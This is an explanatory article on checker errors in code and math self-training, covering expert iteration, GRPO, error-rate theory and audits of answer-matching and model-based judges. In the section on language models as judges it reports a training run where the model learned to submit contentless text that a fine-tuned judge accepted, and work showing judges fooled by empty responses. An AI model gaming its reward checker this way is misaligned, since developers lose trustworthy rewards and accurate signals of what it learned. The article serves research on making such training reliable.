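# False positives in code and math self-training: model-written tests, answer checkers and proof checkers

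## How a model trains on its own checked work

A large language model learns to generate text, including computer code and mathematical arguments, by training on a very large body of existing text. Developers usually then train it further to make it better at particular kinds of task. They can pay people to write good solutions for the model to imitate, but that is slow and expensive. For code and mathematics, a cheaper method is to have the model generate many solutions, use an automatic procedure to accept some and reject the rest, and train the model on the outcome. The procedure is a *checker*, which many papers call a *verifier*.

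*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training. The method depends on the checker being right, but many checkers sometimes accept wrong work, which then goes into training alongside the correct solutions. Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. Some have concluded that an imperfect checker is good enough, while others have seen a model's accuracy collapse.

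### The loop

The developers start with a model and a set of tasks, say a few thousand programming exercises. Training then runs as follows.

1. Take a task from the set.
2. Sample several solutions. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness in each choice, so the same task yields different attempts.
3. Run the checker on each attempt and record 1 for accept or 0 for reject.
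4. Adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using the attempts and their scores.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

The loop can improve a model because attempts vary. If one attempt in ten solves an exercise, the checker can pick that attempt out, and training on it makes similar attempts more frequent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the company DeepSeek, reports a similar pattern. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the most common answer among many samples was right more often, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples did not rise. Training also makes wrong attempts more frequent if the checker accepts them.

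### Two rules for training on the results

Step 4 comes in two main versions. In *expert iteration* the developers discard the rejected solutions and fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, chosen dataset) to reproduce the accepted ones. If D is the set of accepted pairs of task x and solution y, training minimises

loss = −(1/|D|) × Σ log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole solution, token by token, given the task. A single round also goes by the name *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023) the loop alternates between a Generate step and an Improve step. The model stays fixed while it produces the entire batch, and training begins only afterwards, which makes the method easier to run on large models. Details vary from team to team. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, keep at most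 one accepted solution per task and start each round's training from the original model again.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which each output earns a numerical reward and the algorithm makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. When an automatic checker supplies the reward, researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The best-known algorithm for it is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. At first, its rewards came from a second neural network that scored the solutions. A year later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used fixed rules to score mathematics and code, because it had found that models learn to exploit neural scorers during large-scale training.

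GRPO compares the solutions to one task with each other. Each solution i in a group gets an *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable. Two brakes limit the change: a cap on how much credit one update can earn by changing a solution's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

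*DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 solutions. If the checker accepts 4 of the 16, the accepted solutions get an advantage of about +1.73 and the rejected ones about −0.58. If it accepts only one, that solution gets +3.87, so a rare acceptance counts for more, even when the accepted solution is wrong. If it accepts all 16 or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

False positives affect the two rules differently. Expert iteration trains on a wrong accepted solution with the same weight as a correct one. GRPO also rewards the wrong solution, and accepting it changes the scores of the rest of the group. If the checker also accepts four wrong solutions in the earlier example with four correct ones, half the group has reward 1. Each correct solution's score then falls from +1.73 to +1.00, and the four wrong solutions also get +1.00 when they should have had negative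 scores.

When the checker rejects a correct solution, expert iteration only loses a training example, while GRPO makes that solution less likely. Wilf and colleagues chose expert iteration for this reason, since their checker never accepts a program that violates its specification but rejects some correct ones.

### What acceptance establishes

A *unit test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected output. Wilf and colleagues use the example of a function that should sort a list. Their tests require that [1, 2, 3] stay as it is, that an empty list stay empty, and that [3, 2, 2, 1] become [1, 2, 2, 3]. A program that reverses the list whenever the first element is larger than the last, and otherwise leaves it alone, passes all three tests but wrongly turns [2, 3, 1] into [1, 3, 2]. Passing shows only that the program produced the expected outputs on the tested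 inputs, and those expected outputs may themselves be wrong if nobody reliable supplied them.

An *answer-matching checker* extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with an *answer key*, ignoring the steps before it. Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64 and the key is 1/4. The checker accepts a solution that gets 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, although the same step would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. If the key is right, an accepted answer is also right, but the reasoning behind it may not be.

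The crossed-out sixes count as a checker error only if the developers wanted valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi observe that the intended standard is usually a correct final answer, and by that standard the checker was right to accept the solution. Published error rates for mathematics are hard to compare without knowing which standard the researchers applied.

*Proof checkers* need mathematics written in a formal language, where each statement has one exact meaning. One such statement is that if integers a and b are both even, then a + b is even. To prove this, one can write a = 2m and b = 2n for integers m and n, and derive a + b = 2(m + n). The checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of the logic. An accepted proof covers all integers, while a test would cover only a handful. Program verifiers, such as Verus for the Rust programming language, give this kind of guarantee for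 code.

The guarantee is only that the proof or program meets its *specification*, the statement of what it must achieve. If a sorting specification required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that returned an empty list every time would satisfy it. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about the proof assistant Lean, which certifies the formal statement but cannot certify that it expresses the problem people had in mind.

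### Errors and how to count them

A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the checker accepts. A *false negative* is a correct solution that it rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a homely false negative: the key is 1/3, the model answers 12/36, and a rigid comparison finds no match. Three quantities describe how often such things happen:

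- the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts;
- the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts;
- *precision*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only solutions that meet the formal specification, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Measured against the specification, a sound checker has an FPR of zero and a complete one has a TPR of one. Verus is sound but incomplete. Unit tests are closer to being complete than sound. If the expected outputs are right, a correct program passes unless it runs out of time, but some incorrect programs also pass.

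TPR and FPR describe the checker alone, whereas precision also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If p is the share of correct solutions among the samples, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

If 20 of 100 samples for a task are correct, a checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 accepts 18 of the 20 correct solutions and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so most of the solutions it accepts are wrong. On an easier task with 80 correct samples, the same checker accepts 72 correct solutions and only 6 wrong ones. The table gives expected counts for these two cases and two others.

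| Correct among 100 samples | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14% |
| 20 | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 80 | 72 | 6 | 92% |

Hard tasks therefore contaminate the training data most, and they are also the tasks developers most want the model to learn from. The table uses the same checker error rates for easy and hard tasks, though a real checker's rates may differ between them. It also covers only one round, before training has changed p.

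Keeping only one accepted solution per task, a common practice, makes the contamination somewhat worse. Pooling everything the checker accepts from the task with 20 correct samples and the task with 80 gives 120 solutions, of which 90 (75%) are correct. Keeping one random accepted solution from each task lowers the expected share to about 68%, because the hard task now supplies as much data as the easy one. The limit is there to keep easy tasks from dominating the dataset.

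These rates don't show *which* wrong solutions the checker accepts, and that matters a good deal for training. An error is *random* if, among correct solutions and among incorrect ones, its probability doesn't depend on the task or the solution's content. Cai and colleagues assume random errors in their mathematical corrections, and they acknowledge that this assumption fails when, for example, certain phrases make acceptance more likely.

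A *systematic* error depends on the task or the solution. The three sorting tests above accept the reversing program every time, and a comparison that rejects 12/36 will probably reject other unreduced fractions. Gupta and Joshi stress that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but cannot learn to trigger a random one.

On a task that the model never solves, a perfect checker rejects all 16 solutions in a group, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. A checker with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.3 accepts about five of them, and GRPO makes those five more probable. If the checker's errors are random, the accepted solutions differ from one group to the next, so the updates don't consistently favor one kind of wrong solution. If the errors are systematic, the checker accepts the same kind of wrong solution each time, and training keeps making it more probable.

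Errors are *correlated* when the solution and its test or answer key share a mistake, often because one model wrote both. Suppose an exercise asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 and the model's program leaves out the 10. Tests that the same model generates from the same wording may well leave it out too. The faulty program would then pass and a correct one would fail. Generating more tests the same way may not help much.

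### Early history

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to step-by-step reasoning in a language model. They were inspired by expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber had introduced in 2017 as a form of self-play. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, generate reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning whose answer matched the key, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and collected reasoning that led there. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for GPT-J after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. On grade-school word problems it reached 10.7%, against 5.8%. They also found false positives like the crossed-out sixes. CommonsenseQA has five options per question,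 so a guess is right about 20% of the time whatever the reasoning. When they made sampling more random to collect more data, right answers from bad reasoning became more common, and on arithmetic the written steps became meaningless and progress stalled. They left the problem of filtering out bad reasoning open.

In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022), the model generated the tasks as well. These were puzzles written as short programs, such as finding a number c for which c + 50000 equals 174653, and running the puzzle on a proposed solution shows whether it is correct. The team avoided exercises in English because people would still have to vet the descriptions and tests. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 7.5% of the test puzzles within 100 attempts before this training and 20.6% after fine-tuning on a million checked pairs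 of its own. When it was trained on a million pairs from the stronger model Codex instead, it solved 21.5% without checking and 38.2% with it, so much of the improvement came from checking. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) used questions in English. Meta's Llama 2 generated 62,000 interview-style questions, about 52,000 of them distinct. For each one, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama generated unit tests and ten solutions, and the team kept the first solution that passed, which left about 14,000 questions with tests and a solution. Adding these data raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a set of basic Python problems from 20.4% to 40.2% when its prompt contained no examples, while a 7-billion-parameter model stayed at about 37.5%. The team attributed some of the benefit to the models learning the requested output format, so the gains don't show how many of the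 14,000 accepted solutions were wrong.

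## What theory predicts when a checker accepts wrong answers

The Code Llama team filtered and trained once. Developers often repeat both steps, so the wrong solutions that the filter accepts in one round affect the samples in the next. A small mathematical model shows how this can go well or badly.

### Repeated filtering with random errors

For a single task, p is again the share of correct solutions among the model's samples. If training reproduces the accepted solutions in exactly the same proportions, the next round's accuracy, p_new, equals this round's precision.

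The pattern is easier to see in odds, the number of correct solutions per wrong one, or p/(1 − p). Filtering multiplies the correct share by TPR and the wrong share by FPR, so

new odds = old odds × TPR/FPR.

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, each round triples the odds that a solution is correct. A model that starts at 20% accuracy has odds of 0.25, which grow to 0.75, 2.25 and 6.75 over three rounds, so its accuracy rises to 43%, 69% and 87%. After ten rounds, fewer than one solution in 10,000 is wrong, even though the checker still accepts 30% of wrong solutions.

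The odds grow whenever TPR is larger than FPR. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is *Youden's J*, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Rearranging the precision formula gives the change in accuracy over one round:

p_new − p = p × (1 − p) × J / A,

where A is the share of all samples that the checker accepts. Accuracy rises if J is positive, stays put if J is zero and falls if J is negative. A model that never solves the task (p = 0) stays at zero whatever J is, because there is nothing correct to keep.

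### When wrong solutions share a mistake

That calculation used the same FPR for every wrong solution. Suppose instead that the samples fall into three groups:

- 20% are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of them.
- 10% share one mistake, such as failing on an input that no test covers, and the checker always accepts them.
- 70% are wrong in other ways, and the checker always rejects them.

The checker accepts 10 of every 80 wrong solutions, an FPR of 12.5%. Its J is 0.775, compared with 0.6 in the earlier example, so it looks like the better checker.

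Out of 100 samples, the checker accepts 18 correct solutions and 10 with the shared mistake, so accuracy rises to 64% after one round. The shared mistake is then the only wrong answer left, so the FPR rises to 100% and J falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, even though the checker accepts each kind of solution at the same rate as before. Each later round cuts the odds of a correct solution by 10%.

| Round | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, shared mistake | FPR, shared mistake | J, shared mistake |
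|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 12.5% | +0.775 |
| 1 | 43% | 64% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 69% | 62% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 87% | 59% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 41% | 100% | −0.10 |

By round 20 the model is slightly worse than when it started.

In this model, the share of each kind of solution after n rounds is proportional to its starting share times its acceptance rate to the power n, so the kind the checker accepts most often eventually takes over. Correct solutions take over only if TPR exceeds the acceptance rate of every kind of wrong solution the model produces, not just the average rate. If the checker accepted the shared mistake 80% of the time, correct solutions would take over, but the ratio of correct solutions to that mistake would grow by only 12.5% a round. If it always accepted both correct solutions and the mistake, accuracy would stay at 67%.

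J flips in a single round here because I've assumed perfect copying of the accepted solutions, which no real training achieves.

If the model instead changes gradually, with each kind of solution becoming more or less common according to how its acceptance rate compares with the average, accuracy rises until J crosses zero, peaking at about 54%, and then declines.

A developer could not predict any of this by measuring J before training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systematic errors in general, because their rates can change during training, whereas the rates of random errors stay constant. In the paper's experiments, the initial FPR did not predict how training ended.

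Some systematic errors depend on a feature that correct solutions can also have. Suppose a checker accepts every solution that contains a certain phrase, and otherwise accepts 90% of correct solutions and no wrong ones. Repeated filtering makes the phrase more common until every solution contains it. The checker then accepts everything, and accuracy stays at the share of phrase-containing solutions that were correct at the start. A model that starts at 20% accuracy ends at 50% if that share was 50%, or at 5% if it was 5%.

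Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage of solutions containing the trigger, calculated from true correctness. It is positive when those solutions are correct more often than the model's other attempts at the same tasks. For triggers that were common at the start, the sign of the conditional advantage largely distinguished runs that leveled off from runs that collapsed.

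### Selection under GRPO

Expert iteration is easy to model because it copies accepted solutions. GRPO instead changes the probabilities of solutions through advantages. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how random checker errors affect GRPO. The paper groups the many possible solutions to a task into a few recurring *modes*, such as a standard method or a typical slip, each either correct or wrong. Choosing a mode is then like choosing a slot machine in a *multi-armed bandit*, the textbook problem of learning which of several machines pays best.

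Let b = 1 − p be the share of wrong solutions. The average reward is q = TPR − J × b. A correct solution earns TPR on average, which is J × b above the mean, and a wrong one earns FPR, which is J × (1 − b) below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the average advantages of correct and wrong solutions differ by J/σ.

With b = 0.8, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, correct solutions get an average advantage of +0.97 and wrong ones −0.24. A perfect checker would give +2.00 and −0.50. The errors halve the gap but leave the signs alone. Rad and colleagues put this gap into the GRPO update and get

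db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]² × (S_correct + S_wrong).

Here η is the learning rate, S_correct is the chance that two random correct solutions belong to the same mode, and S_wrong is the same chance for two random wrong solutions. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the wrong share shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows towards one if J is negative. At J = 0, it has no tendency to grow or shrink. The equation resembles the *replicator dynamics* that biologists use to model natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread.

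Rad and colleagues predict that when J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, which they call "rate, not fate". As a rule of thumb, they say that learning with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. In their coding experiments with random errors, learning changed direction around J = 0, as predicted. They keep the claim in the abstract listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, writing that noise "primarily" rescales convergence time.

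Training speed also depends on σ, which varies with the kind of error the checker makes, even when J is the same. For example, two checkers can both have J = 0.3 when 80% of solutions are wrong. If the first accepts no wrong solutions but only 30% of correct ones, J/σ is 1.26. If the second accepts every correct solution and 70% of wrong ones, J/σ is 0.70, so training is slower with the second checker at this stage. The order reverses late in training, because the second checker then accepts almost everything, which makes σ tiny and gives each rare rejection a large effect. The share of wrong solutions eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker never rejects a correct solution, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

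The claim about the final outcome rests on several assumptions:

- **Separate tasks.** The analysis follows one task with a fixed set of modes, and ignores what the model learns from other tasks.
- **Some initial success.** The model already solves the task occasionally.
- **Equal treatment.** The checker accepts all correct modes at one rate and all wrong modes at another.
- **Constant rates.** TPR and FPR stay the same during training. Rad and colleagues allow for drifting rates, but the sign of J then gives only the direction at that moment.
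- **Small steps and fresh samples.** Each update is small and uses new solutions from the current model. The equation describes the average path, and a finite group of G solutions adds random fluctuations of a size proportional to 1/√G.
- **No drift penalty.** GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is switched off.

The shared-mistake example breaks the equal-treatment assumption. It also breaks the assumption of constant rates, because the overall FPR changes with the mix of wrong solutions. Under equal treatment and positive J, the theory predicts that the wrong modes even out as they shrink, but in the example one of them displaces the rest. Once only correct solutions and the shared mistake remain, the equation applies again with J = −0.1 and predicts that the model will move towards the mistake.

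The drift penalty matters even when checker errors are random. Rad and colleagues find that, with the penalty on, the share of wrong answers settles strictly between zero and one, where the pull of the rewards balances the pull of the reference model. When J is positive, this share is lower than the reference model's. The pull of the rewards is proportional to J/σ, so checker errors can move the balance point and change the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

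### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, it seems natural to adjust the rewards for them. Cai and colleagues derive two ways of doing this for random errors. Let r be the observed reward and r* the true one, both 0 or 1, and let FNR = 1 − TPR be the false negative rate. The observed reward averages FPR for a wrong solution and 1 − FNR for a correct one. One formula covers both cases:

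average of r = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r*.

Solving for r* gives the *backward correction*:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1, an accepted solution gets a reward of 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. A correct solution's average reward is then 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a wrong one's is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as with a perfect checker. The denominator is J (TPR − FPR), so a weak checker produces extreme rewards. At a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.4, they are +6 and −4, which makes training unstable.

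The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the FNR. It gives each accepted solution a small positive weight and each rejected one a large negative weight, chosen so that the weights of correct solutions average to zero. On average, training then directly lowers the probability of wrong solutions only, and correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose. To estimate the FNR, Cai and colleagues send a random tenth of the rejected solutions to a small language model and count how many it accepts. They assume that every solution the original checker accepted is correct, so their estimate is too low if there are many false positives.

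Neither correction has any effect if the developer uses it as the reward in standard GRPO. Both are linear functions of the observed reward, and GRPO cancels any such change when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that standardization and use the corrected values directly.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the average update, and multiplying them only changes its size. Random errors multiply the average reward by J and add a constant, so the uncorrected update still points the right way on average, at J times the proper size. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe correcting for these errors as effectively a change in learning rate. Cai and colleagues note that the choice of constant can still matter in practice, with small groups, a cap on each update and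 a drift penalty.

Correcting for the average error rates doesn't fix systematic errors. In the shared-mistake example, the FPR is 0.125 and the FNR is 0.1, so the backward correction gives 1.13 for an accepted solution and −0.16 for a rejected one. Correct solutions then average 1 and wrong solutions average 0, as intended. But the shared mistake gets 1.13 every time, more than a correct solution gets on average, while the other wrong solutions get −0.16. To fix this, the developer would need a way to tell the shared mistake from a correct solution, which the checker's verdict doesn't provide.

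Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains when the checker's errors are systematic, and they recommend improving the checker as well. Their test with content-dependent errors varied only the false negative rate and held the false positive rate at 20%, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that the checker always accepts.

### How good a checker has to be for one round

A related line of theory asks when filtered data are good enough to train a new model. It grew out of worries about *model collapse*, the decline in quality when models train on other models' output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a generator that labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share e of the labels wrong. A checker filters the labels, and a simple linear classifier trains on what is left. With unlimited data, they prove that the new classifier reaches 100%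 accuracy if

e < 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR),

and 0% if e is above that threshold.

The condition holds exactly when precision is above 50%. With two classes, all the wrong labels for an example agree, so the classifier learns whichever label is more common in the accepted data. If the checker has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the condition holds as long as the generator is wrong less than 75% of the time. That limit is 50% without a checker and 100% with a perfect one.

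Under repeated filtering, the model that started at 20% correct improved even though its 80% error rate was above the 75% limit. The two results differ because they make different assumptions about training. Repeated filtering assumes that the model copies the accepted solutions in proportion, so it improves from 20% to 43% correct. The 75% limit assumes that training makes the model always give the majority answer, so correct answers lose out at 43%. When a task has many possible wrong answers, however, the correct answer may well be the largest single group at 43%.

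Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Their checker accepted every answer within 1% of the truth, plus a random share of the others. Without filtering, a new model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator when the threshold in the formula reached about 0.65, which means accepting roughly 54% of wrong answers. They call this turning point close to the generator's error rate, but their reported accuracy of about 20% implies an error rate of about 80%. It falls between the theorem's 0.80 and the 0.50 that exact copying would predict.

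 the paper, whose full title is *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), analyzes linear regression models that retrain again and again on data filtered by a possibly biased checker. Whether filtering helps in the short term depends there on the amount of generated data, the checker's bias and how strictly it selects. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation with a weak checker, where training on about 10,000 filtered examples worked better than training on more.

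A checker's error rates also depend on whose work it is checking. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and kept those that a selector model assigned the highest probability. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting with it was about as good as selecting at random. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a model that beat the original. The threshold computed from the measured acceptance rates ranked the two selectors correctly, unlike their skill at writing summaries.

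## Audits of answer-matching checkers in mathematics

Applying the theory requires knowing a checker's error rates, which several teams have measured for mathematics. Some audits count the wrong final answers that a checker accepts. Others look for right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which no rule for comparing answers can detect.

### How rule-based checkers compare answers

Most answer-matching checkers are *rule-based*, meaning they follow explicit rules, written by programmers, for when two answers count as equal. The checker extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the model has to put it in. It then removes irrelevant differences in notation, such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the answer key. One of the checkers tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) makes this comparison in three stages. It accepts the answer if the text is identical to the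 key. Otherwise, it accepts a number within 0.01% of the key. If that fails too, it uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal.

Answer-matching rules reject many correct answers. In one example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the checker rejected a model's answer of 45° because the key gave the angle as π/4. In another, the key was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and the checker rejected the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

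A rule-based checker accepts a wrong answer mainly when its rules are too loose or the key itself is wrong.

### Error rates of rule-based checkers

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics and an average recall (TPR) of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall drops to 0.35 to 0.58.

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four mathematics training sets. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each final answer was equivalent to the answer key, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives their results for solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The science questions cover subjects such as physics and finance, where correct answers vary more in form.

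| Checker | Lowest precision on the four math sets | Average TPR, math | TPR, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Accepted answers can be wrong even when precision is high, because GPT-4o also compared them with the answer key and didn't solve the problems itself. If the key is wrong, the audit counts a solution that repeats the mistake as correct.

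On Skywork-OR1, a difficult problem set, the Hugging Face checker had a precision of 0.988 and a TPR of 0.877. If half the solutions were correct, its FPR was about 1.1%. On problems that the model solves only 5% of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of about 81%, so even with a checker this strict, about 19% of the solutions accepted for training could be wrong.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked only at rejected answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model attempt about 250,000 problems four times each, and collected 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker rejected. Two other language models reexamined these answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. Ordinary language in the answer or the key caused the most of these rejections, followed by formatting and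 then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

*TinyV* reports in its abstract that over 38% of the model's responses suffer from false negatives, but 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The model produced about a million answers and the checker accepted at most about 774,000 of them, so the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that were rejected, was at least roughly 10%. Cai and colleagues found a similar rate on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, where their rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, according to Gupta and Joshi.

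Xin took 4,990 answer keys, none of them model solutions, rewrote each in ways that could not change its meaning, and measured how often four checkers still accepted it. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the checkers. About 2,000 of the keys were synthetic, and on keys from existing datasets alone the range was 57.5% to 88.3%. Many rejections had trivial causes. In the default setup of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of rejections, and an added period could be enough. These rates don't predict how many correct answers a checker would reject in training, because models don't produce every rewrite equally often.

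Xin also created wrong answers by changing numerical keys by one. Three of the checkers rejected all of these. The three-stage checker rejected them when the key was below 10,000 but accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more, because its 0.01% tolerance allows an error of 1 at 10,000. If the key is one million, it accepts any number within 100 of it.

This checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall, but that rate mostly reflects the share of test cases with a key of at least 10,000 (206 of 1,287). The checker would never accept an off-by-one answer on the AIME, an American high-school contest whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, but it would always accept one on counting problems with large answers. Off-by-one errors are common in counting, so a model could earn the same reward for the error as for the correct count. Xin did not train a model against the checker,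 so it isn't clear how much a model would learn from this.

### Language models as judges

Developers can ask a language model to compare the answers, so that 45° is accepted for π/4. These *model-based judges* handle unfamiliar notation better than rule-based checkers, but they often accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' test on the 500 MATH problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its J was therefore about 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi also describe a model with the opposite tendency, which accepted only 2% of wrong solutions but rejected 39% of correct ones.

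Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model judge, which checked only the answers that the rules had rejected. The judge can recover correct answers, but it can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge, the true positive rate on Skywork-OR1 rose from 0.877 to 0.903, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

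Despite the trade-off, the combined checker improved training results. Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3% with the combined checker and 55.0% with rules alone. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues gained 2.6 to 2.8 points from the same arrangement with their own small judge, and that the judge's FPR is unreported.

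Huang and colleagues then tried to improve their judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, its TPR rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But using the fine-tuned judge in training gave worse results. The team had GPT-4o grade samples of the model's work throughout the run, and for about 450 updates its scores stayed close to the judge's rewards. Then the rewards rose sharply, GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The model had learned to submit text that the judge accepted even though it contained no real answer. Even the best version of the model from this run scored only 55.6%.

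The rewards also diverged from GPT-4o's scores on two other training sets, after about 400 updates on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on science questions. The model trained on the science questions scored 35.9% on a difficult science test, down from 36.4% before training.

The team also tested the judges directly on 13 kinds of deliberately empty or misleading answers. Fine-tuning had made their judge more likely to accept some of them, but the original judge also accepted many, even though the model being trained never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to find the flaw. If so, the successful run is little evidence of what would happen with a stronger model.

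A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much more robust. It accepted about 1% or less of the main types of bad answer, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's in the one training run that used it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which Gupta and Joshi also survey, found that even large commercial judges could accept responses with no content, and that larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

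### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a task asks for the area of a circle with a diameter of 4. The radius is 2, so the area is π × 2² = 4π. A model might mistake 4 for the radius and also forget to square it, which gives π × 4 = 4π. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer matches the key. With a diameter of 6, the same mistakes give 6π, but the correct area is 9π.

Training on circles of many sizes would discourage this method, because it works only when the diameter is 4. Bad reasoning is harder to remove when it produces the right answer on most training tasks.

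Finding out how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning requires grading the steps. Papers in this area often call the share of right answers with wrong reasoning the "false positive rate", which is different from a checker's FPR.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) cut the share of correct-answer solutions with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4% in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early study of grade-school word problems. The share seems to be higher on harder problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people grade solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models step by step. For the largest Qwen model, the share rose with the difficulty of the problem set. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics had a lower share than a general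 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

Wang and colleagues also found that drawing more samples does not eliminate false positives. With more attempts, a model is more likely to reach the right answer at least once, but some of those right answers come without a valid solution. This matters for self-training, which often takes many samples of a hard problem and keeps those whose final answer matches the key.

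*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found a lower rate: 66 of 996 solutions with right answers (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less out of 7. Human graders gave points for covering the steps of a reference solution, so a valid but unusual method could lose points.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the errors in solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained by rewarding only the final answer.

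| What went wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored a condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| The numbers happened to work out | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| The model generalized from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
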